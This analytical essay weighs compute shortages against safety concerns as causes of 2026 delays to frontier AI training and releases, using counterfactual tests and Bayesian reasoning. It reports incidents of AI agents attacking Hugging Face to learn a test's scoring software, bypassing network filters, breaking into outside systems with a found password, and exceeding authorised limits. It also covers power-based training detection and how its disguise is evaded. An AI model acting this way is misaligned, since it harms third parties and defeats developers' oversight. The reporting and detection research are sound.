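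The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* mentions one theory in circulation, that new compute deals made the June release possible. The timing fits this theory, but it fits a safety explanation equally well, because Anthropic doubled its safeguards team at almost the same time. Someone who blamed a chip shortage would have predicted a June release because of the new lease, and someone who believed Anthropic would have predicted the same month because the classifiers were ready by then.

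Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model in June. It had confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June, eight days before the launch, and Bug called the coming release an advertisement to investors. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic stopped calling the model too dangerous just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. A wish to impress investors could explain why Anthropic hurried in May, but not why it held the model back in April, when a public release would also have impressed them.

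Events after the launch are more informative. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic planned to charge for it separately from 8 July, but postponed the change to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The company was evidently still rationing the model, and it was still paying high prices for short-term capacity.

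The shortage therefore continued after the release, so Anthropic did not need to wait for it to end. It released a Mythos-class model while short of chips by charging more and limiting use, and both methods were available in April. This is the best argument against compute as the sole cause of the delay. Compute may still have contributed, because the rationing was tolerable after the SpaceX lease and a large price cut but might have been much harsher without them.

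### What would settle the dispute

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, thinks that safety concerns and a compute shortage both delayed the release. The public evidence fits his view best. The model's hacking ability was real, Anthropic did substantial work on safeguards before the launch, and the restriction to cybersecurity is hard to explain by a chip shortage. The company was also clearly short of compute, which affected the price and the limits on subscribers. However, this evidence does not prove that both factors delayed the release.

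A launch plan from March or April 2026 could show whether compute or safety delayed the release, if it recorded how much compute Anthropic expected to need for a general release, how much it had, and when it expected the safeguards to be ready. If the plan set aside enough chips for a spring launch, safety caused the delay. If Anthropic kept waiting after the safeguards had passed their tests because the Colossus chips weren't yet available, the cause was compute. If the chips and the safeguards both became ready only in June, Ball is right in the strictest sense, and neither a larger data center nor a faster safety team would have been enough on its own to bring the release forward.

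## Training runs and releases that developers say they held back for safety

The dispute over Mythos concerned a finished model. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed training, and both cited safety.

### OpenAI's reinforcement learning pauses in August

On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

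That finding helps explain why OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL). An agent that tampers with the scoring software can get a high score, and RL would then make it more likely to tamper again.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Earlier in August, the company had also stopped internal work with the unreleased GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI began giving selected organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run.

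### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model run code, browse the web or operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

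OpenAI's sentence is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, the company stopped all training of its best models. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could continue, because learning to predict text doesn't require tools. News reports generally described a pause in training, but the wording also allows the second, milder reading.

OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge. At least part of the pause ended within about nine weeks. Mowshowitz noted in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. A developer could hardly finish and test such models without letting them use tools. The pause may still apply to some of what OpenAI is developing.

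OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In late October, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If that version replaced 6.1, the public waited at most eight weeks longer than planned. The version number doesn't show whether OpenAI repaired the shelved model or trained another.

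### Anthropic's pause over the summer

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own that came to light in late July. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a narrower pause, which covered its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) and so meant that other RL training could continue. The company had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

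NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarised further details that Anthropic later gave in its prospectus. A mistake in a test with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. An RL environment with the same fault could have rewarded a similar break-in, so it made sense to pause the risky environments first.

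### The pretraining run that moved to January

Anthropic disclosed a longer delay in the risk factors of the prospectus it published on 26 October. It had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The run had not started, although NDTV wrote that Anthropic had "paused training" of the model.

On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) presented the delay to a much wider audience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside proposals for AI legislation. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.) Amodei added that no incident, or credible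 suspicion of one, had led to the delay. The summer pause, by contrast, was a response to things that had already gone wrong.

The essay gives alignment as a second reason, while the accounts of the prospectus mention only theft. Anthropic may have left alignment out because the risk factor was about security, or it may have added alignment to the plan later. The difference matters for predicting when the run can start, because a company can test whether a cluster is secure more easily than whether a model is aligned.

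The length of the delay is also less precise than the headlines suggest, because six weeks is only the minimum. Moving a run from 1 November to 31 January, a delay of 13 weeks, would still fit Amodei's description. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

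Amodei wrote in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Six more weeks of small experiments could improve the eventual run. The next model would then be late by less than the full delay, or arrive on the delayed date but stronger.

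Amodei also listed changes that would be hard to fake. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and it was moving more than 100 others. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 percent of its staff, but probably a larger share of its researchers. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models and started to replace outside suppliers' software with its own.

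### The hold on releases and the 14-day wait

Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until its classifiers are better at detecting misuse. The hold evidently doesn't cover every new model, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it released Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Tech Trenches describes the hold as applying to "some newer models". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, reports that in late November unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale.

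Withholding a model from customers protects the public from misuse but does little to slow research if the developer's own staff can use it. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that progress appears to be speeding up only when these internal models are counted.

After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model internally in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the wait experimental and sees it as a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better successor without human guidance.

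Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its 5.2 models 48 days later. If it finished training new models at that rate and each one counted as advancing the frontier, researchers would be waiting to use a new model 29 percent of the time. The slowdown would be at most 29 percent, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait and lose only the new model's improvement over it.

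Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This would be far more restrictive than the much shorter voluntary wait. At one new model every 48 days, Anthropic would train the next model before it could use the last one for capabilities research, so its researchers would always work at least one model behind.

### Google, Meta and a delay that officials imposed

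Google restricted access to a new model but had no comparable gap in its releases. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited initial access, and in late October Mowshowitz wrote that the model was still in its evaluation period. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the last of four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Argon's case is closer to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April than to a training pause.

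Google's releases also show how a pause can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's first essay on slowing the frontier. Google still released several new models just before Anthropic's postponed run was supposed to begin.

In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company had postponed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He used the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown, on the grounds that companies can restrain themselves without an agreement. The delay is hard to check because Zuckerberg is the source for it.

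Governments have also held models back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that US officials had made OpenAI postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because they had decided that its abilities resembled those behind the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A delay imposed by a government gives little evidence of how cautious the developer is.

### What outsiders could confirm

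People outside the companies could confirm several of the incidents, but far less about the pauses that followed.

| Hold | Evidence from outside | What depends on the developer's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's RL pauses in August | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and METR investigated it | That training stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's September pause | The release of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 suggests that some work resumed | Which work stopped and when it resumed |
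| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports that OpenAI dropped the October release | The results of the internal tests |
| Anthropic's RL pause over the summer | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | Which environments stopped, and for how long |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None of the run itself, but the prospectus carries legal liability | The original date, the new date and the reason |
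| Anthropic's release hold | Unnamed insiders described powerful unreleased models | When the classifiers are good enough |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No outside check announced in the essay, according to Tech Trenches | Whether staff obey it |

In 122 test runs in late July, the AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. This supports Anthropic's reason for caution but doesn't establish that the company paused any training.

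METR had the best opportunity to see Anthropic's plans because its researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, including when the prospectus disclosed the delay. But they were there to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Anthropic redacted much of what they found.

### The commercial explanations

The simplest sceptical theory is that Anthropic missed its deadline and called the delay a safety measure. A critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused the company of rebranding a missed schedule as "heroic moral restraint" and then asking the government to make its competitors wait. Tech Trenches stresses that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the schedule.

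The timing of the prospectus weakens this theory. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the planned November start, so it was not inventing an excuse for a date it had already missed. It could still have known in October that chips or data would not be ready. Even Tech Trenches believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Jacob Young, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that an employee would expose the company if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. This is a good argument against the claim that the run secretly started on time, since many people would notice a cluster of that size running. It is weaker against the claim that management had mixed motives, because an engineer may know that a run didn't start in November without knowing why.

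Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that Anthropic is doing more than delaying a run, and points to the researchers it has moved to safety work. Moving them does take them away from other work. But the delay could still be a natural gap between two rounds of pretraining, because a company that expected to be idle for six weeks might well move people then.

### Why products kept shipping

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and it released the 5.2 models ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. Responding to the same complaint, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

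The continued releases are poor evidence that the pretraining delay is fake. Delaying a run from November to January affects products in 2027, so customers would have noticed nothing in the autumn even if the delay was real.

But the delay could become expensive later. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was necessary to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

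A rough upper limit on the cost comes from assuming that the delay pushes Anthropic's whole revenue curve back by six weeks. Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. At that growth rate,

share of revenue lost = 1 − 1.45^(−42/91) ≈ 16 percent,

where 42 is the number of days in six weeks and 91 the number in a quarter. On the third quarter's revenue, that would be about $2.6 billion. The real loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. Still, even a tenth of that amount would be an expensive way to get a favourable headline.

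### The stock listing

The blog Tech Trenches lists times when Anthropic's warnings about AI came close to a product launch or a financing event. The delay first appeared as a risk disclosed to investors and, once the shares were trading, as an example of responsible leadership. The blog's author admits that he can't prove anyone deliberately timed these announcements.

Anthropic had to disclose material risks before it sold shares, which explains the October date, but it was free to choose the November date. Waiting until after the listing may have let Amodei write more openly, but the essay then could not help sell the initial shares. Investors who read the prospectus carefully already knew about the delay.

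The share price is weak evidence for either side. The shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, the Associated Press reported. If investors had expected a costly setback, they would have had a reason to sell. However, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The shares had also been recovering before the essay appeared, rising 24 percent from the $73.85 that Profile gives for 25 November to the $91.88 that the Associated Press figures imply for the last close before publication.

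### Whether regulation would favour Anthropic

Some critics accept that Anthropic delayed the run but think it did so to win support for rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents would write rules designed for companies with large legal teams and shut everyone else out. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and embedded evaluators, while a challenger must pay the same amount with far less money.

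Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection. A small startup would face the cost only once it was close to building a frontier model, and by then it would already be spending enormous sums on compute. Unlike a fixed cost, the 60- to 90-day wait would most hurt the company with the best new model, because that company has the most to gain from using the model in research. The wait could therefore help the companies behind it catch up.

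Critics have stronger evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. On 18 October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law. In his November essay, Amodei says states should mostly be free to go further than any federal law.

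The draft gives a good reason to compare Anthropic's essays with the bills the company supports, but it doesn't help establish whether the pretraining run was delayed. A company can delay a run for safety and then use the delay to argue for a law that would also benefit the company.

### Critics who want longer pauses

Other critics accept that the pauses are real but consider them far too short. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He pointed out that the companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, according to Tech Trenches.

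METR's measurements support the complaint that the delay is too short. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the company stopped all work for six weeks every year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92, so it would still advance about 77 percent faster than before the acceleration. At the bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3 times, it would still advance 15 percent faster. To offset the speed-up in the central estimate, Anthropic would have to stop all work for half of each year, and the present delay stops only one kind of work.

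Critics also see a conflict between what Anthropic tells investors and what it tells the public. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. In his essay, Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised". The two positions are compatible if people still do enough of the research. The delay also shows that Anthropic will take at least some steps alone.

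Amodei argues that a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Dearnaley defends the same position with invented odds. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent when Anthropic builds advanced AI first but only 60 percent when a rival does, he considers stopping alone a bad bet.

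That argument leaves out how Anthropic's participation affects its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he calls its safety standard "woefully inadequate". Dearnaley's numbers can include this effect. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, then

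chance of a good outcome = (1/3 × 80 percent) + (2/3 × the rivals' chance).

Without Anthropic in the race, the chance of a good outcome is 60 percent. With Anthropic in it, the total falls below 60 percent if the added competition lowers the rivals' chance by more than ten percentage points, to less than 50 percent. Dearnaley's conclusion therefore holds only if the drop is smaller than that, and no one has measured it.

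## How to tell a compute limit from a safety pause

People who argue over whether a pause was long enough usually assume that safety caused it. That assumption can be tested by asking what the developer would have done with more chips or with fewer safety concerns.

### Two questions about a late training run

Suppose a developer planned to start a training run on 1 November and missed the date. Would the run have started on time with ample compute but the same safety concern? Would it have started on time with the same compute but no safety concern?

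| On time with ample compute? | On time without the safety concern? | What caused the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The compute shortage |
| No | Yes | The safety concern |
| Yes | Yes | The combination, since neither would have been enough alone |
| No | No | Either would have been enough alone, or something else held up the run |

A chip shortage and a safety concern can together delay a training run, because safety work needs chips too. If a run needs 180,000 of a developer's 200,000 chips and safety tests need 40,000, the developer could start on time either by finding 20,000 more chips or by skipping the tests.

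If both answers are no, an outsider also has to ask whether the run would have started on time without either obstacle. A yes rules out other causes, such as a flaw in the training method.

These yes-or-no answers don't show how much of a delay each cause explains. In a simple case,

start date = the latest of (planned date, date the chips are ready, date the safeguards are ready).

If a run is planned for 1 November, the chips arrive on 1 December and the security work ends on 15 January, the run starts 75 days late. Dropping the security work would recover 45 of those days, while getting the chips sooner would recover none. Either obstacle alone would have caused the first 30 days of delay.

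Even when a delay is for safety, the developer may not have chosen it out of caution. A government may have ordered it, as with Fable 5, or the developer may have been under less visible pressure. Mowshowitz observes that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right or wrong choice in ways that are not obvious.

### What each explanation predicts

Outsiders can rarely answer the two questions directly, but they can compare what happened with what each explanation predicts.

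| Test | If compute was the limit | If safety was the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage held back | One that needs many chips, such as pretraining or public release | The one where the risk arises, even if holding it saves few chips |
| Use of the freed chips | There are none, because the chips were missing or already busy | Safety tests, other research or service to customers |
| Usage limits and prices | Tight limits, high prices and expensive short-term rentals | No change, or looser limits while training waits |
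| Rivals with the same suppliers | Similar delays at about the same time | Delays only at developers that act on the same concern |
| Arrival of new capacity | The run starts soon afterwards | The run still waits for the safeguards |
| Condition for resuming | None, or a vague one | A specific one, which the developer announces early and meets before it restarts |
| Statements under securities law | The company tells investors that a shortage delayed the run | The company tells investors that safety work delayed the run |

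An outsider first has to establish which stage the developer held back, and news reports can get this wrong. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, although they apply to pretraining that has not begun. The article also quotes Amodei's essay, in which he writes that Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Saving chips would be an odd reason to restrict its own researchers, because Anthropic seems to have prioritized research over customers during the compute shortage of early 2026.

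Competition can force AI companies to cut prices even during a compute shortage. In the autumn, Anthropic was struggling to secure computing power and warned investors that it might use more short-term capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Yet in September it cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent, Yeni Şafak reported, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July.

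Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand may be nearing saturation, while Mowshowitz blames a series of models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. If either is right, chips limited Anthropic's sales less in the autumn than in the spring. But a chip shortage could also have caused the slowdown.

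Comparing rival developers is a weak test because those with the same supplier may have ordered at different times. The comparison does show that an incident does not always lead to a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during security tests, much like those by Anthropic's models, but Google still released four frontier models in the autumn.

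A resumption condition is good evidence of a safety pause if outsiders can tell when the developer has met it. They can't with the conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, because each company judges its own compliance. Developers can also rewrite their conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without publishing the full definition of the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy defined the dangerous capabilities for the fourth level.

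If a company tells investors that safety work has already delayed a model, that is much stronger evidence of a safety pause than a warning that safety work might delay one. The delay could still have a second cause.

### Weak results and commercial timing

A model is sometimes late for reasons other than chips or safety. In 2024 Anthropic removed a mention of its planned Claude Opus 3.5 from its website, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2024). A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only models that were available and tested. Amodei said the company still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to give a timetable. The report doesn't mention a chip shortage or a safety concern, and the model may have performed worse than expected.

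A developer delayed by weak results is likely to say nothing about dates, skip a version number or change the training method for its next model. Weak results can also resemble a safety problem, since an AI agent that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product.

Commercial timing can favour a pause. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the slowdown is a "strategic retreat" and notes that both companies were seeking market dominance before listing their shares.

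Amodei describes a business benefit of caution. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says customers and the media can have a similar effect. Attracting good researchers would offset some of what a company loses by pausing, so the loss is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

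The timing of an announcement can have a different explanation from the timing of a delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, then settled at about $1.3 trillion. That could explain why the company wanted favourable publicity in late November, but not why it postponed a training run before 26 October.

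### How a shortage and a pause affect each other

A shortage makes pausing cheaper because a developer can use the freed chips to serve customers. If a six-week pause frees 200,000 chips,

value of the freed chips = 200,000 × 42 days × 24 hours × $2.40 ≈ $480 million,

using the earlier market rent for an H100. In a glut, many of those chips might sit idle. The earlier upper limit on Anthropic's lost revenue from a six-week delay was $2.6 billion, and a tenth of that is $260 million. If the true loss is near the lower figure, a company short of chips could come out ahead on a pause.

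Signs of a chip shortage are weaker evidence against a developer's stated safety reason than critics of safety pauses often assume. A developer with a real safety concern will be more willing to pause during a shortage, when it would give up less training by doing so. Sincere pauses should therefore also be more common during shortages.

Compute that arrives during a pause can speed up the next run. After a six-week pause, the 145-day run in the earlier example would still finish on its original date if the developer could complete it in 103 days, which would take 41 percent more chips. At growth of 3x a year, capacity needs almost four months to rise that much, but one large delivery could add enough chips at once. The pause would then not delay the finish, although the developer would lose the chance to finish early.

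Safety work can also create a compute shortage. If Anthropic will train its next model only inside one of its isolated clusters, it can't use its other chips for the run. The company could then have plenty of compute in total but too little that meets its security standard, and whether to call the cause "compute" or "safety" would be partly a matter of definition.

A government could deliberately combine compute limits and safety pauses. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has discussed limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, or blocking training until the safeguards are ready. He prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A compute cap would be easier to check, but it would stop every company at the same level, however much it had invested in safety.

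A pause by one developer can also help its rivals. If Anthropic paused training and used those chips to serve customers, it could rent less short-term capacity, which another developer could then use for training. The industry would then slow down less than the paused company did.

### Combining clues without counting them twice

Bayes' rule offers a way to combine the tests. Start with the odds that safety rather than compute caused a delay, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The ratio is how probable the clue is if safety was the cause, divided by how probable it is if compute was. These numbers are invented for illustration:

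| Clue | Probability if safety was the cause | Probability if compute was the cause | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prospectus gives security as the reason | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The company moves engineers from training to security | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Many new chips arrive just before the new start date | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

With even odds at the start,

odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3,

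or a 57 percent chance that safety was the cause.

Suppose a reader also sees an essay by the chief executive and two news articles that all give the same reason. The estimate should stay near 57 percent. Once a company has put a reason in its prospectus, its chief executive will repeat it whether or not it is the real one, and journalists will report it. The later statements are therefore about equally likely under both explanations, and their ratio is close to 1. If the reader instead counted each as a new clue with a ratio of 2, the odds would rise to almost 11 to 1, or 91 percent.

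A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence more than once. Usage limits, high chip rents and expensive short-term contracts may all reflect one shortage. Treating them as three separate clues, each with a ratio of 1/2, cuts the estimate from 57 to 14 percent, while counting the shortage once cuts it to 40 percent. Even that may be too low, because a shortage also makes sincere pauses more likely. If this raises the ratio to 0.8, the estimate is 52 percent.

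The right ratio for a later clue is therefore its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, given all the earlier clues.

The calculation also assumes that the cause is either safety or compute. If, after all the evidence, there were a 20 percent chance that the real cause was weak results or commercial timing, the probability that it was safety would fall from 57 to 46 percent.

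### Verdicts on five delays

The percentages below are judgements, not results of a Bayesian calculation. An obstacle counts as "enough" if it would have delayed the model by itself, so the percentages for two causes of the same delay can add up to more than 100.

| Case | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's smaller training run | Better returns on reinforcement learning, with a chip shortage as a second reason | About 90% that safety was not important; about 70% that returns mattered more than chips |
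| Claude Mythos | Safety, probably together with compute | About 80% that safety was enough; about 60% that compute contributed |
| OpenAI's August hold | Safety | About 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsafe behaviour in tests | About 80% |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Safety, possibly together with compute | About 80% that safety was enough; about 40% that compute was enough |

For GPT-5, the most useful test is what happens when new capacity arrives. If chips alone had held OpenAI back, it should have started a 10²⁷ FLOP run soon after its capacity grew, but Josh You did not expect one before 2027. Bob McGrew said pretraining was on hold until the returns on reasoning fell, which in effect makes resuming it depend on cost rather than risk.

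The tests give mixed results for Mythos. The restriction to cybersecurity fits the safety explanation, while the high price and the Colossus lease fit the compute explanation. Compute was probably not the only cause, because Anthropic was still rationing the model after its public release.

OpenAI's August hold is the clearest case of a safety pause, because outsiders confirmed the attack and the company stopped the stage of training that carried the risk. A company about to run out of chips would also have been unlikely to cut its prices, as OpenAI did in July. Concern for its reputation probably played some part. Pressure from staff can make a company both more cautious and more eager to look cautious, and Fortune reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build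 a way to slow frontier development if needed.

OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU. OpenAI probably didn't lack the chips to serve customers, because it released Astra 6.2 within eight weeks of the planned date. Safety concerns are harder to separate from weak results, since many customers would also reject an agent that exceeds its permissions.

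Anthropic's delayed pretraining is the hardest case to classify. The safety motive was public before the planned start date, because *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the technical staff the company had already moved to safety work came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Moving pretraining engineers is more disruptive if management wants the next run to start as soon as possible than if the run has to wait for chips anyway.

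The best evidence for a compute limit is that the postponed run is due to start in January, just after Anthropic expects to have all the capacity it is renting from SpaceX. The full capacity is due by December 2026 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its compute in the first half of the year. No public statement connects the delivery to the run's start date, and part of the capacity was running long before December. Still, the dates are so close that there is only about a 55 percent chance the run would have started in November without the safety concern.

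Comparing drafts of the prospectus might help date Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the public version contained more risk disclosures than the confidential draft Reuters had seen. If the delay was one of the additions, Anthropic may have made the decision shortly before it published the filing.

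If the SpaceX chips are running in January and Anthropic still postpones the run because its safeguards are not ready, the safety explanation becomes much stronger. If the run starts as soon as the chips arrive and the company publishes nothing about its security work, the compute explanation becomes more plausible.

### Why a busy data center may not be training

Satellite images can show when a developer finishes a building or installs cooling equipment and generators. This helps date when capacity arrives, but the images cannot show what the chips inside are calculating.

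Total power use has a similar weakness. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the power that a cluster draws above its constant overhead. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating at close to full power and exchanging results at roughly 70 percent of full power. With the model's settings, training averages about 90 percent of peak power and serving customers about 50 percent. A site training on 100,000 chips would therefore draw about as much power as one serving customers with 180,000 identical chips.

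An outsider would need to know how many chips were switched on to tell these sites apart. Even then the comparison would be uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues chose the serving level themselves and real demand changes from hour to hour. During a shortage, a developer that pauses training will probably use the chips to serve customers instead, so they will stay in use.

The rhythm of power use distinguishes training from serving better than its level does. Training repeats the same cycle about once a second, while serving has no steady rhythm because requests join and leave at every step. The training rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking. This method, from sonar and gravitational-wave research, finds the most likely path of a drifting signal through noise.

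In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases. It needed only two power readings a second. At that rate of false alarms, inspectors who checked every five minutes would still get about three a day, so they would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. When the simulated operator tried to hide the training, the most effective disguise worked against up to 73 percent of the five-minute checks, but the tracker still caught at least 87 percent of the runs over a full day.

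Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data center. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can cause false positives.

### Measurements on individual chips

Measurements on real hardware are more accurate but require physical access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training 17 language models, running those models (inference), and doing 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished the three types of work with 97 percent accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data.

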